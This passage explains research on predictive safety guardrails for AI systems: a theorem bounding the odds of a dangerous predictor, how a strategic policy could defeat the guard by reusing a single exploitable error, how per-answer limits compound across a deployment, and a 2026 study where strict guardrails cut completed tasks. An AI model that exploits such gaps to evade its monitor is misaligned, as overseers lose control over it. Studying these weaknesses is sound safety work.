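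The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among random ones with similar training error, and the factor by which training can raise that share. Neither can be computed directly in practice, so the argument that the product is small is indirect. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate risk on many occasions in a coordinated way. In one example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If a predictor had an independent 1% chance of making each of the 10,000 necessary errors, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

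A strategic policy weakens this argument because it can do the coordinating itself. As with ProSh's critic, the policy needs only one error that it can use repeatedly, and a neural network's errors on similar questions are unlikely to be independent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from the theorem's scope, along with honest mistakes from too little data or computing power.

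The guardrail proposed by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues judges one answer at a time. It withholds an answer if releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by a set factor or more, compared with giving no answer. If that factor is two, seven answers that each stay just under the limit could raise a 1% risk to about 56%. The researchers set a separate limit for the whole deployment and state that keeping each answer under its own limit doesn't guarantee that the deployment stays under the overall one. They suggest dividing the overall limit among the answers or keeping a running budget, but leave the design of such a budget to future work.

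*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails for language-model agents that use a model's forecast of what an action will lead to. Giving the forecasts more influence did not steadily improve safety. The strictest use of them helped in some environments and with some models, but it could reduce the number of completed tasks and require much more computing.
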